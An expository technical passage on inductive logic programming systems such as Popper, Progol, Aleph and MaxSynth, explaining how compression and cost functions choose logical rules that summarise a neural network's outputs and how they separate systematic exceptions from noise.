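Cropper and Morel introduced Popper in *Learning Programs by Learning from Failures* (2021). Popper generates a complete rule set, tests it on the examples and uses any failure to shrink the search space. If the rule set covers a rejected scene, Popper discards every more general rule set, because those would cover the scene too. If it misses an accepted scene, Popper discards every more specific one.

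Because Popper runs each rule set directly, it can discover that H covers odd(3) even though the proof uses H twice. The order of literals in a bottom clause can't make it miss a rule, and no single example determines which rules it considers. *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules* (Cropper and Cerna, 2025) extends Popper into a system called Reducer and proves that Reducer always learns an optimal hypothesis if one exists in the hypothesis space. An optimal hypothesis has the fewest errors on the training examples and, among hypotheses tied on errors, the fewest literals.

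The user still chooses the vocabulary and the maximum hypothesis size, and the guarantee holds only if the search finishes. If Reducer runs out of time, it returns the best hypothesis it has found. In Cerna and Cropper's tests, Popper scored between 0% and 55% on the six Zendo tasks because it could not negate an invented predicate. On some tasks, Popper proved in less than a second that its language contained no solution. Someone describing a network would then know to change the vocabulary or the form of the rules rather than try another seed.

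⊥-Popper adds bottom clauses to Popper as a preprocessing step. It uses ideas from inverse entailment to generate constraints that limit which programs Popper has to consider, which can shorten learning on hard problems. These constraints are safe for rules like R1, because any non-recursive rule that covers a scene subsumes the scene's bottom clause. Requiring recursive rules to subsume the bottom clause too would wrongly exclude H.

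Another way to shrink the space is to look only at the background knowledge. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2026), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, give an example with eight predicates and more than three million possible rules of at most four literals and four variables. Their system, Shrinker, removes rules that cannot belong to an optimal hypothesis, such as those that require a number to be both even and odd. It also removes rules with redundant conditions. In the block world, Shrinker could exclude any rule that requires a block to be both red and blue. In the best case, ten seconds of preprocessing cut the learning time from over ten hours to two seconds.

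Cropper and colleagues prove that Shrinker removes only non-optimal hypotheses, but the proof is relative to the background knowledge Shrinker is given. If no block in the listed scenes rests on two others, Shrinker can treat on(A,B) and on(A,C) as the same condition. A network might respond differently to a red block that rests on both a blue block and a green one, and an investigator whose scenes never included such an arrangement would lose the rule for it.

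Reducer prunes using the negative examples as well. It discards a rule if removing one of the rule's conditions would let in no more negative examples. On scenes s1 to s6, colour(A,red) can be removed from R1 in this way, because none of the rejected scenes has anything on a blue block. Reducer would therefore discard R1 in favour of "something rests on a blue block", even though the network computes R1. It keeps R1 once the investigator adds s7, the rejected scene with a green block on a blue one.

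## How does compression choose between candidate rules?

Several rules often fit the same scenes about equally well, and Progol picks the one that most shortens the description of the data. Suppose an investigator queries 200 scenes and the network accepts 100 of them. Rule R1, which accepts any scene with a red block on a blue one, covers 80 of the accepted scenes and 5 of the rejected ones. It is wrong about 25 scenes, the 5 rejected scenes it covers and the 20 accepted scenes it misses.

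### Description length

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the 200 scenes, and the sender wants to transmit the network's outputs. The sender can transmit each output directly, which takes 200 bits at one bit per scene, or transmit R1 and identify the 25 scenes it gets wrong. There are about 2¹⁰⁵ ways to choose 25 scenes out of 200, so identifying them takes 105 bits, plus 8 bits to state that there are 25. If each of R1's four conditions takes five bits to write down, the whole message is 133 bits long, which saves 67 bits.

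The principle of minimum description length (MDL) is to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(E|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(E|H) is the number needed to state the data E with its help. Adding rules increases the first term and, if the rules are any good, reduces the second.

The sum also has a meaning in terms of probability. An efficient code gives short messages to probable things and long ones to improbable things, so that something with probability P gets a message of −log₂ P bits. The total length is then

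−log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(E|H) = −log₂ [P(H) · P(E|H)]

A hypothesis H that takes L(H) bits to encode has prior probability 2^−L(H), so each extra bit halves that probability. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of H given the data E is proportional to P(H) · P(E|H), so the hypothesis with the shortest total message is also the most probable.

Muggleton derives a version of this for error-free data, where a hypothesis either explains all the examples or has probability zero. The plain list of examples also counts as a hypothesis. A hypothesis H that explains all the examples is 2^(|E|−|H|) times as probable as the list, where |E| and |H| are the lengths in bits of the list and of H, and the exponent |E|−|H| is the compression.

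This reading is reliable only if the prior is. Muggleton imagines a teacher who picks rules with certain frequencies, and a learner who knows those frequencies and uses them to set the code lengths. For a neural network, nobody knows how often training produces each rule. Code lengths also depend on the vocabulary. If the user supplied a predicate red_on_blue(S), R1 would shrink to one condition and its prior would rise from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻⁵, even though the network had not changed.

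### Progol's score

Progol counts atoms instead of bits. An example costs one atom to list, and so does each condition of a rule. The score of a rule is

f = p − n − (c + h)

Here p is the number of positive examples the rule covers, leaving out any that Progol has already removed, n is the number of negative examples it covers, and c is the number of literals in its body. The last term, h, is an estimate of how many more literals the rule needs before it is complete (Ramakrishnan and Ma, 2007, *CS 6604* lecture notes).

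For the block network h is always zero, because accept(S) has no output to compute. It matters for rules that do have an output, such as the one for multiplication, mult(M,N,P) ← dec(M,K), mult(K,N,Q), plus(Q,N,P). When the body contains only dec(M,K), getting from K to the output P takes two more literals, mult(K,N,Q) and plus(Q,N,P), so h is 2.

R1 has four body literals and covers 80 accepted scenes and 5 rejected ones, so f = 80 − 5 − (4 + 0) = 71. The actual saving is 70 atoms, because R1's head is also an atom and c doesn't count it. Every rule has one head, so this doesn't affect the ranking, but a rule with a score of 1 saves nothing.

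### The search

Progol could score every candidate above the bottom clause, but it can usually avoid this by working out how good a rule's descendants could possibly be. Adding a condition to a rule can never make it cover more scenes. At best, the new conditions remove all the rejected scenes and keep all the accepted ones. No descendant can therefore score more than

g = p − (c + h)

Suppose the rules on the way to R1 have the following coverage, with each row adding one condition to the row above.

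| Condition added | p | n | c | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (accept everything) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| has(S,A) | 100 | 100 | 1 | −1 | 99 |
| on(A,B) | 95 | 60 | 2 | 33 | 93 |
| colour(A,red) | 85 | 25 | 3 | 57 | 82 |
| colour(B,blue), which gives R1 | 80 | 5 | 4 | 71 | 76 |

The first condition, has(S,A), lowers the score because every scene contains a block. A learner that required every step to improve the score would stop there. According to Muggleton, his earlier system Cigol had this problem with the multiplication rule, where only the last of several steps produced any compression. Progol continues past has(S,A) because the bound for that condition is 99.

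The algorithm resembles A\*, a standard method for finding shortest paths. Progol keeps a list of unexpanded candidates, takes the one with the highest f, and adds its refinements to the list. It doesn't refine a rule whose bound is zero or less, or whose body has reached the user's length limit. It also doesn't refine a rule that has a positive score and covers no negatives, because more conditions could only make the rule longer. The search can end when the best rule so far scores at least as high as the bound of every candidate left on the list. For example, if the rule "accept if there is a green block" covers 40 accepted scenes, its bound is 38. Once Progol has found a rule that scores 71, it doesn't need to examine any refinement of the green rule.

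This is how Muggleton can guarantee the best rule in the bounded space without scoring every rule. The guarantee holds only if the search finishes, and users can limit the number of candidates it examines. Imperial College London's *Progol5.0 source code and examples* (2009) reduced the default limit to 200 nodes. The mutagenesis problem had about 2,500 candidates above each bottom clause, so a search there could reach the limit before finding which was best.

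Version 5.0 can also consider every rule that ties for the highest compression, if the user turns off an option called full pruning. This is useful for describing networks. If the vocabulary included sizes, and the large blocks in the queried scenes were exactly the blue ones, "a red block on a large block" would tie with R1. An investigator who saw both rules would know to query a red block on a small blue one.

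### Allowing errors

Although the score merely subtracts errors, Muggleton's 1995 algorithm accepts only consistent rules, so it cannot return R1 here.

The test Muggleton printed is even stricter if taken literally. Suppose that adding a fifth condition to R1 gives a rule that covers 50 accepted scenes and no rejected ones, for a score of 45. Muggleton's theorem guarantees a consistent rule here. But the test applies only to the highest-scoring rule found so far, which is still R1, and it fails because R1 has errors. The search would run out of candidates and report "no compression". The theorem holds if the algorithm chooses its best rule from only the consistent ones, which is presumably what Muggleton intended.

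Imperial College London's page on Progol describes the program as trading errors against the length of the hypothesis, so in later use it was not restricted to perfect rules. The settings that control this are easiest to see in Aleph, and Srinivasan's *The Aleph Manual* describes two of them. `noise` is the largest number of negative examples that a rule may cover, and its default is zero. `minacc` is the smallest acceptable value of p/(p+n), and its default of zero allows any rule. To get R1 from the 200 scenes, a user would have to raise `noise` to at least 5. With 2,000 scenes of the same kind, R1 would cover 50 rejected scenes, so `noise` would have to be at least 50. R1's p/(p+n) is 0.94 in both cases, so it makes more sense to set `noise` very high and control errors with `minacc`.

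Aleph's compression score is P − N − L + 1, where L is the total number of literals. For R1 this gives 71, the same as Progol's f. But Aleph uses this score only if the user asks for it, and its default, P − N, has no penalty for length. Aleph instead limits clauses to four literals by default, one fewer than R1 has. Someone who runs Aleph on a network's outputs with the default settings is therefore not choosing rules by compression, and could miss R1 for two separate reasons.

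### The number of queries

R1 misses 20 of the accepted scenes. Suppose that four of these contain a green block on a yellow one, and that the network rejects no such scene. This gives a second rule, R2:

accept(S) ← has(S,A), colour(A,green), on(A,B), colour(B,yellow)

R2 covers four further scenes and has four body literals, so f = 4 − 0 − 4 = 0. Progol keeps only rules with positive scores, so it drops R2. If the investigator queried 2,000 scenes instead, and everything occurred at the same rates, R2 would cover 40 further scenes and score 36. Progol would then keep R2, so the summary would gain a second rule even though the network had not changed.

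More generally, suppose the investigator makes N queries. Let a be the share of them that are accepted scenes newly covered by a rule, and r the share that are rejected scenes it covers. Then

f = N(a − r) − c

when h is zero, and Progol keeps the rule if N is greater than c/(a − r). For R2, a is 0.02 and r is 0, so the threshold is 200 queries. A four-condition rule for a quirk that shows up in one query out of a thousand needs more than 4,000.

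Counting in bits gives the same result with a different threshold. In the two-part message, R2 reduces the number of exceptions from 25 to 21, which saves about 12 bits, but its four conditions take 20 bits to encode. With 2,000 scenes, it reduces the exceptions from 250 to 210 and saves about 118 bits. R2 starts to shorten the message at around 340 scenes. Any code of this kind will behave similarly, because the number of bits needed to encode a rule stays about the same while the number needed to encode the exceptions grows with the data.

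This is sensible when the data come from nature. Four scenes are weak evidence that the network accepts green blocks on yellow ones in general, and forty are much stronger evidence, so a learner should be more willing to believe R2 after forty. But a scientist usually has a fixed amount of data, whereas someone studying a network can run it as many times as they like, and so controls how detailed the summary becomes. If one network gets a summary of three rules and another gets thirty, the second network may be more complicated, or someone may have queried it more.

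The choice of scenes has the same effect. If the investigator had chosen 20 of the 200 scenes to be ones that only R2 covers, R2 would have scored 16. Listing every scene ten times under different names would also raise R2's score, from 0 to 36, even though the copies add no information about a network that always gives the same output for the same input.

One way to keep rules from becoming more detailed just because there are more queries is to increase the penalty for each condition along with the number of queries. If each condition counts as ten atoms when there are 2,000 scenes, R2 scores 40 − 40 = 0, as it did with 200 scenes. Aleph lets users define a scoring function based on a rule's coverage and length, but they then have to work out which rules the search can safely skip. A simpler option is to report the number of queries and each rule's coverage with the summary, so that readers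 can see which rules are there only because the sample was large.

### One rule at a time

A search from one seed produces one rule. To build a rule set, Progol uses a covering loop:

1. Take the first positive example that remains.
2. Build its bottom clause and search for the best rule.
3. Add the rule to the background knowledge.
4. Remove every example that now follows from the background knowledge, and start again.

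If the search finds no rule that gives compression, Progol adds the example itself as a fact. Assuming no other rule compresses the remaining examples, the output is R1 plus twenty facts such as accept(s57). This output agrees with the network on 195 of the 200 scenes, a fidelity of 97.5%. But the twenty facts don't apply to new scenes. R1 alone agrees with the network on 175 scenes, or 87.5%, which is a better guide to how the description will do on new scenes of the same kind.

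The loop is greedy and takes the best rule at each step without considering what will be left over. Suppose a different network accepts 100 scenes. Fifty have a red block on a blue one, and the other fifty have a green block on a yellow one. R1 and R2 describe this network perfectly with ten literals. By coincidence, 30 scenes in each group also contain a white block, and none of the rejected scenes do.

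If the seed is a scene with a red block on a blue one and a white block somewhere, R1 scores 50 − 4 = 46. The rule "accept if there is a white block" has only two conditions and covers 60 scenes, so it scores 58 and Progol chooses it. This leaves twenty uncovered scenes in each group, so R1 and R2 now score 16 each and Progol adds them too. The result has three rules and thirteen literals, and the white rule is unnecessary.

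If the seed had no white block, Progol would have found R1 or R2 first. The other rule would then have scored 46 against 28 for the white rule, and the final set would have been the shortest one. The order of the examples therefore determines which set Progol returns. Aleph's `induce_max` command searches from every positive example, so its result doesn't depend on their order. Srinivasan warns that the resulting rules usually overlap a great deal, and that the user needs a separate program to choose among them.

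Another approach is to score whole rule sets. *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MaxSynth that looks for the rule set with the lowest total of literals, false positives and false negatives. In the white-blocks example, R1 and R2 together score 10 and the set of three rules scores 13, so MaxSynth would choose the shorter set regardless of the order.

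Even when the search compares whole sets of rules, its choice still depends on the number of queries. For the first network with 200 scenes, R1 alone has 5 literals and 25 errors, a total of 30. Adding R2 gives 10 literals and 21 errors, a total of 31, so R1 alone is the best choice. With 2,000 scenes, the total is 255 for R1 and 220 for the pair, so the pair is better.

### An exact code

Both Progol and MaxSynth treat one literal as equal to one error, which is convenient, but there is no particular reason it should be true. Sharma and colleagues replace this count of literals and errors with the length in bits of an actual message. They use minimum message length (MML), a close relative of MDL that is explicitly Bayesian and always encodes the hypothesis first and the data second.

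The worked example uses the numbers 0 to 9. The background knowledge lists which are prime, even or odd. The positive examples are f(2) and f(5), and the negative example is f(3). The hypothesis f(X) ← prime(X) correctly covers both positive examples but wrongly covers the negative one.

| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| How the conditions are divided into rules | 0 |
| Which predicate the rule uses | 2.0 |
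| How the variables are arranged | 0 |
| How reliable the rule is | 6.5 |
| How many examples it covers | 3.6 |
| Which numbers are the examples | 2.0 |
| Whether each example is positive or negative | 3.4 |
| Total | 17.5 |

The first and third parts take zero bits because a rule with one condition and one variable can have only one form. With three conditions, there would be three ways to divide them into rules, and choosing one would take log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

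Encoding the predicate takes −log₂(p) bits, where p is its share of the background facts, so predicates that are true of more things take fewer bits. Sharma and colleagues count 16 facts, four of them about primes, which gives 2 bits. Their list contains only 14 facts, which would reduce the predicate to 1.8 bits and the total to 17.3.

The reliability part contains two probabilities, one for examples that the rule covers and one for those it doesn't. The first is 0.88, so a number covered by the rule has an 88% chance of being a positive example. Two covered examples are positive and one is negative, so their labels have probability 0.88² × 0.12 = 0.093 and take −log₂ 0.093 = 3.4 bits. The receiver also needs the number of covered examples to know how many labels to decode with each probability. Encoding that number takes many bits here because the code is designed for accurate rules. An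 accurate rule would cover only the two positive examples, but this one covers three examples.

The code must still specify which numbers are the examples. The rule covers four numbers (2, 3, 5 and 7), including all three examples. There are four ways to choose three numbers out of four, so this takes 2 bits. If a rule covered all ten numbers, there would be 120 ways to choose three, which would take log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits. Unlike a simple count of errors, the code therefore penalises rules that cover many things nobody has observed.

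The simple count and the exact code can favour different choices. The simple count is 3 for the prime rule, which has two literals and one false positive, and 2 for an empty rule set, which misses two positive examples, so MaxSynth's measure favours having no rule. Progol's score for the prime rule is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so Progol would drop it too. The exact code favours keeping the rule. An empty set saves the 2 bits for the predicate but needs 6.9 bits instead of 2 to specify which numbers are the examples, and it makes two errors instead of one.

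Sharma and colleagues compared the costs by generating 10,000 random rule sets for each of 30 tasks and checking which one each cost selected. They found no significant difference in accuracy on the ordinary versions of the tasks. The exact code did better at all eight training set sizes they tried between 1 and 500 examples, with the largest gain, 6.8 percentage points, at a single example. It also did better when most of the examples had the same label. In a separate test, a learner that used an approximation of the code was ahead by 9.2 points when every example was positive and by 25.9 when every example was negative.

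An investigator with thousands of varied queries would probably gain little from the exact code. It could help more if the investigator can make only a few queries, or if the network gives the same output nearly every time. But the part of the message that identifies the examples is questionable, because it treats their selection as something for the hypothesis to explain, when in a study of a network the investigator selects them. If the investigator mostly queried scenes with a red block because red blocks seemed interesting, the code would favour rules about red blocks just because of that choice. Leaving this part out would fix the problem, since the sender and receiver can agree on the scenes in advance, as in the example with 200 scenes.

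The exact code also makes the search harder. MaxSynth minimises a plain sum, so it can discard many rules early and still find the best set. The MML objective is not linear, so Sharma and colleagues approximate it with straight-line segments, and their learner isn't guaranteed to find the best rule set.

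## Does compression separate the rule from the noise?

Compression should leave random errors out of a rule set. Listing one error as an exception takes one atom, while a rule that covers it needs at least a head and a condition. A rule for errors shortens the description only if it covers several at once, and errors with nothing in common rarely fit a short rule. Muggleton, Srinivasan and Bain (1992), in *Compression, Significance, and Accuracy*, added artificial noise to their data and found that a compression measure reliably marked the noise as incompressible.

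In *ILP with Noise and Fixed Example Size*, McCreath and Sharma found that their system Lime handled noise better than Progol and FOIL. They compared the three systems again on noisy chess endgames in *LIME*. Lime scores a whole rule set by its probability given the data, while Progol scores one rule at a time. The systems also differ in other ways, so the scoring may not explain the whole gap. Most later experiments used learners that score whole rule sets, with labels from games, puzzles and scientific data rather than from neural networks.

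### Flipped labels

In the early 2020s, the ILP systems that were best at recursive rules, such as Popper, looked for rule sets with no errors, so a few wrong labels could ruin the result. *Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2023) introduced MaxSynth, which tolerates errors and minimises the number of literals plus the number of errors. MaxSynth generates small rule sets in order of size and tests each one on the examples. It keeps any that covers at least one positive example, even if it also covers negative ones, and a solver then finds the combination with the lowest total. MaxSynth can skip many candidates. For instance, if a rule covers only six positive examples, any more specific rule with over six literals would add more literals than it removes errors.

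One of the test tasks was to learn how scores change in rock-paper-scissors from 464 examples. In one run, with 10% of the labels flipped, MaxSynth found better and better rule sets:

| Rule set | Literals | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 139 | 139 |
| A player's score never changes | 2 | 103 | 105 |
| Two rules, for ties and losses | 11 | 70 | 81 |
| Three rules, for ties, losses and wins | 18 | 41 | 59 |

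The last rule set is correct. It leaves a player's score unchanged after a tie or a loss and adds one after a win. It makes 41 errors, close to the 46 expected from flipping a tenth of the labels. MaxSynth stopped there because no further rule removed more errors than it added literals.

The full comparison had 42 tasks. Twelve had clean labels, 24 were the same twelve with 10% or 20% of the training labels flipped, and six used real data with an unknown amount of noise. MaxSynth was significantly more accurate than Popper on 25 tasks, about equal on 13 and significantly worse on 4. Here are some of the results, in percent of test examples predicted correctly:

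| Task | Labels flipped | MaxSynth | Popper | Aleph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | 10% | 100 | 63 | 73 |
| | 20% | 100 | 59 | 50 |
| Zendo, second task | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | 10% | 100 | 64 | 65 |
| | 20% | 100 | 58 | 60 |
| Lists of even numbers | 0% | 100 | 100 | 57 |
| | 10% | 100 | 52 | 52 |
| | 20% | 100 | 51 | 51 |
| Minimal decay | 0% | 75 | 100 | 100 |
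| | 10% | 65 | 76 | 85 |
| | 20% | 58 | 68 | 73 |
| Drug toxicity | unknown | 74 | 64 | 83 |

With 30% of the labels flipped in rock-paper-scissors, MaxSynth still scored over 90%, while Popper and Aleph scored below 55%.

Aleph's low scores aren't evidence against Progol's compression, because Hocquette and colleagues ran Aleph with its default scoring function, which ignores the length of a rule. Some of these scores also don't show that Aleph chose bad rules. In rock-paper-scissors with 20% of the labels flipped, Aleph reached the 20-minute time limit and returned nothing, so it scored 50%. The result at 30% probably has the same cause. Zendo is a fairer test because Aleph finished within five minutes, and its rules were still much less accurate than MaxSynth's. This fits the researchers' explanation that Aleph overfits because it doesn't penalise length.

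Popper's losses are even less surprising, because it searched for an error-free rule set and the data had no good one. Later versions of Popper can learn from noisy data.

### Mistaking a rule for noise

MaxSynth did worst on minimal decay, where it scored 75% even though every label was correct. In this game, pressing a button sets a counter to five, and doing nothing lowers it by one. The correct description has two rules, of five and six literals, and makes no errors, so its total of literals plus errors is 11. MaxSynth instead returned a description with five literals, probably the rule for pressing the button, which missed two positive examples, for a total of 7.

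The task had only 54 examples. If MaxSynth did drop the rule that covers doing nothing, keeping it would have added six literals and removed two errors. With the same mix of examples, the task would have needed a little over 162 of them before the rule removed more errors than it added literals. In that case, the compression score treated a real part of the game as two errors in the data. Hocquette and colleagues cite Paul Vitányi and Ming Li's observation that MDL treats perfect data as the product of a simpler hypothesis with measurement errors added.

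The assumption that exceptions to a short rule are noise is a poor one for many neural networks. If a network always gives the same output for the same input, its outputs contain no measurement errors, and every exception is something the network really does. Leaving out rare behaviour may still be worthwhile because it shortens the description, but the reader should know that the omitted cases are real behaviour, not noise.

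MaxSynth was less accurate than Popper on four clean tasks besides minimal decay. On buttons, a game whose correct description has ten rules and 61 literals, it scored 80% and Popper scored 100%. It was one point behind on three of the Zendo tasks, and the two systems tied on the other seven clean tasks. Looking for noise in clean data therefore reduced accuracy substantially only on minimal decay and buttons.

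### Seven cost functions

MaxSynth differs from Popper and Aleph in both how it searches and what it minimises, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the cost function. In *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, Hocquette and Cropper (2026) avoided this problem by testing seven cost functions in a single system, Popper. They set no time limit, so Popper always found a rule set with the lowest possible cost. The tests covered over 1,000 tasks in 25 domains, including games, chemistry and image descriptions. The table shows how often each cost function gave the most accurate rules in a domain, with ties counted for every winner.

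| What Popper minimised | Domains ranked first |
|---|---|
| Errors, then literals | 15 |
| Errors plus literals (description length) | 10 |
| False positives, then false negatives, then literals | 8 |
| Errors | 7 |
| False negatives, then false positives, then literals | 5 |
| False positives, then false negatives | 4 |
| False negatives, then false positives | 3 |

In this table, "then" means that the later quantity only breaks ties. No cost function was best in every case. Average accuracy was 88% for errors alone, 87% for errors then literals, and 83% for description length.

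How well description length performed depended heavily on the number of positive examples. With fewer than ten, it did significantly worse than the other cost functions, because few rules saved more than they added to the total. On a task about faults in a satellite's batteries, the search learned no rules with it. On another task, about a university department, the rule set with the fewest errors had five literals and covered five positive examples and two negative ones. Using it would have added seven to the total and saved five, so the search rejected it. With more than 100 positive examples, however, description length did better than all the other cost functions. This is encouraging for anyone studying a network, since generating more examples requires only the computing time to run it.

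Description length had among the highest precision, meaning that most of the examples its rules accepted were positive. But it had the lowest balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and negative examples. A summary of a network produced this way would probably be right about most of the inputs it classifies as accepted, but it would miss many others that the network accepts.

Twelve of the domains were noisy, and nearly all of these used real data rather than flipped labels. Scoring rules by description length beat scoring them by errors alone on five of the twelve and lost on four, and errors alone had the best average. This seems to conflict with the idea that a length penalty is what protects against noise. A likely explanation is that users had already limited the size and form of the rules, so Popper couldn't add a separate rule for every bad label.

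*Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles* (Liu and Cropper, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. On 37 tasks, the paper compared Popper's final rule set with the set found during the search that was most accurate on test data. If the final rules were overfitted, an earlier set should have been more accurate. The average gap in accuracy was 0.0 points when Popper minimised errors and then literals, and 0.5 when it minimised description length, compared with 12 when it minimised false negatives first. A small gap doesn't prove that the final rules were good, since the earlier ones could all have been bad too. Combining the rule sets from each run by weighted vote barely changed the accuracy for the first two cost functions. The combined rules averaged 85% for description length and 78% for errors then literals, the reverse of the order in the larger study, so the results evidently depend a great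 deal on the choice of tasks.

Preferring shorter rule sets among those with equally few errors didn't always help. It raised accuracy by one point on Zendo and lowered it by four on the Alzheimer's drug data. Hocquette and Cropper found a significant effect on synthetic tasks but not on real ones. They suggest that people who invent tasks usually give them simple rules, which favours a learner that prefers simple rules. A network's behaviour could resemble either kind of data, so results on Zendo alone are weak evidence that compression will work on a network.

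When the goal is to describe a network, the choice between these cost functions depends partly on how readable the rules need to be. In Shrinker, Cropper and colleagues also minimise errors first and literals second, so removing a single error justifies any number of extra literals. For the block network with 200 queried scenes, this ordering would add R2, the rule for a green block on a yellow one, because it removes four errors. Progol's score drops R2. The ordering would also add a long rule for one odd scene if the size limit allowed it. The resulting rules would match the queried scenes more closely but could be too long to read.

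### Examples with only one label

Counting literals and errors also works badly when nearly all the examples have the same label. If every example is positive, the rule "accept everything" makes no errors and is as short as a rule can be, so it always gets the best score under MaxSynth's measure. Sharma and colleagues tested their minimum message length (MML) code on training sets of 20 and 50 examples that ranged from all positive to all negative. The code was more accurate on average than the simple count in all twelve conditions, significantly so in eleven.

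The code does better because it counts the bits needed to specify which possible inputs are the examples. Suppose there are 1,000 possible scenes, R1 covers 100 of them, and the learner sees 20 accepted scenes. Specifying those 20 scenes takes 138 bits under "accept everything", which covers all 1,000, but only 69 bits under R1. R1 therefore saves 69 bits, far more than the 20 or so needed to write down its conditions.

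The learner that used an approximation of this code gained up to 50 points, the maximum possible, on some tasks with only one label, and its worst loss was 4.8 points.

But these gains may not apply to a network. The researchers chose examples by their labels, whereas someone querying a network usually chooses the scenes before seeing the labels. If 20 scenes chosen at random from the 1,000 were all accepted, "accept everything" would be a very reasonable conclusion, since a network that computed R1 would accept all 20 less than once in 10²⁰ tries. The MML code would still rank R1 higher. It is better suited to cases where someone has recorded only the inputs that a network accepted.

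Sharma and colleagues gave random labels to between 10% and 50% of the training examples and found no significant difference between the code and the simple count. Some of the random labels would have been correct by chance, so this noise is milder than flipping the same percentage of labels.

### Four sources of apparent noise

When a network supplies the labels, an exception to a rule can arise in at least four ways.

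Some networks output probabilities, and a program then randomly samples the output from them. Language models usually work this way. If the block network gives a scene a 90% chance of acceptance, about one in ten queries on that scene will return a rejection.

A network may compute a number and accept a scene if the number is above a threshold. For inputs near this decision boundary, a slight change in lighting can change the output. Two pictures of the same arrangement may therefore get different outputs, even though the same picture always gets the same output. If the background knowledge doesn't include lighting, the two pictures have identical descriptions, so no rule can distinguish them.

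A misread predicate can make a scene look like an exception to the rule when the network's output fits the rule but the facts given to the learner are wrong. If someone records a purple block as red, for example, R1 may appear to cover a scene that the network rejects. Programs that detect concepts automatically make such errors too.

Some exceptions to R1 may be systematic because the network follows another rule in those cases. For example, if the network accepts every scene with a green block on a yellow one, the scenes that R1 doesn't cover are not mistakes, and they belong in a complete description of the network.

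Tests with randomly flipped labels are most relevant when a network's outputs are sampled at random. In both cases, the wrong labels have no pattern that a rule could capture, so the search should ignore them. The match is imperfect because the tests flip every label with the same probability, whereas a network may be almost certain about some scenes and undecided about others. If the undecided scenes have something in common, such as a partly hidden block, the unusual outputs will be concentrated in those scenes.

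Flipped labels are a worse model of misread predicates. A wrong label affects every rule that covers the example, but a wrong fact affects only the rules that use it, and longer rules tend to use more facts. Suppose 5% of the recorded colours are wrong. R1 mentions two colours, and both will be correct in only about 90% of the scenes it should cover. For a rule that mentions one colour, the figure is 95%. The errors therefore push the learner towards shorter rules, even if the network computes the longer one.

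The tests reward a learner for ignoring exceptions, which is the wrong behaviour when the exceptions are systematic. A learner that treats every flipped label as noise can score 100%, because the test examples have their correct labels. Systematic exceptions would also appear in the test examples, so a learner that ignored them would lose accuracy. This is roughly what happened with minimal decay, where the two examples that MaxSynth missed followed a rule of their own. We can't tell from MaxSynth's success with 30% of the labels flipped whether it would find R2.

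### Telling the sources apart

Someone with access to the network can often find out which kind of exception they have by repeating a query in different ways.

| Source of the exception | Same picture again | New picture of the same scene | Recorded facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | output may change | output may change | correct |
| Decision boundary | output stays the same | output may change | correct |
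| Misread predicate | output stays the same | output usually stays the same | wrong |
| Systematic exception | output stays the same | output stays the same | correct |

Repeating each query and taking the majority output can remove most of the noise from random sampling. If each output has a 10% chance of being the unusual one, the majority of five outputs will be the unusual one less than 1% of the time. If the program that runs the network reports the probabilities, an investigator can label each scene with its more probable output without repeating queries.

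Drawing several pictures of each scene helps measure the errors caused by decision boundaries. If the network accepts seven pictures of one arrangement and rejects three, every rule set in the vocabulary must get at least three of the ten wrong. The minimum error rate is the share of all pictures that are unavoidable errors of this kind. R1 was wrong on 25 of the 200 scenes, or 12.5%. If the minimum were 2%, most of R1's errors would need another explanation, such as a missing rule or wrong facts.

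Repeating a query takes one exception at a time. A larger sample tests for patterns among them, because a rule for systematic exceptions gains support as the sample grows, as R2 did. Random sampling delays this but does not prevent it. Suppose a rule has c conditions and applies to a share a of the scenes, none of which an existing rule covers. If the network would always accept these scenes but each output has a probability ε of being flipped, the rule's score after N queries is about

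f = aN(1 − 2ε) − c

The factor 1 − 2ε appears because each flip removes a positive example and adds a negative one. For R2, a is 0.02 and c is 4, so the score becomes positive after 200 queries when there are no flips, 250 when ε is 10%, and about 333 when ε is 20%.

A rule that fits random flips by luck loses support as the sample grows. Suppose that, in a sample of 200 scenes, the search considers 2,500 rules with four conditions, each covering five scenes that the network should reject. With 20% of outputs flipped, the chance that all five are flipped to acceptances is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. On average, 0.8 of the 2,500 rules will fit by luck in this way, each scoring 5 − 4 = 1, which is enough for Progol to keep it. If the sample is expanded to 2,000 scenes, a lucky rule will cover about 45 more scenes, of which only about nine will be accepted, and its score will fall to about −26. With 2%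 of outputs flipped, the average number of lucky rules in the 200-scene sample is 0.000008.

Testing a suspicious rule directly usually takes fewer queries than expanding the whole sample. The investigator can make ten new scenes with a green block on a yellow one and query the network on each. With 20% of outputs flipped, about eight should be acceptances if R2 is real, and about two if it fit the original sample by chance. These scenes should be left out of the compression score because they would inflate it.

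A new rule can only add acceptances, so it can't fix a systematic exception that is a rejection. Suppose the five rejected scenes that R1 covers all contain a yellow block, and none of the 80 accepted ones does. A learner that can use negation could write:

accept(S) ← has(S,A), colour(A,red), on(A,B), colour(B,blue), not odd(S)

odd(S) ← has(S,C), colour(C,yellow)

The new condition and the definition of `odd` add four literals and remove five errors, so they are just worth including even in the sample of 200 scenes. With 2,000 scenes, they would remove about 50 errors.

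Some ILP systems look for this kind of structure. Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, present an algorithm that learns a general rule, then searches for patterns among its exceptions, and then among the exceptions to those. They argue that a learner should distinguish exceptions from noise, and that people find rules with exceptions easier to understand because they reason that way. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, extended ILASP, which Fossemò and colleagues applied to recipe preferences, so that it can learn rules with exceptions from noisy data. The extended system was more accurate than earlier ILP systems on many of their datasets.

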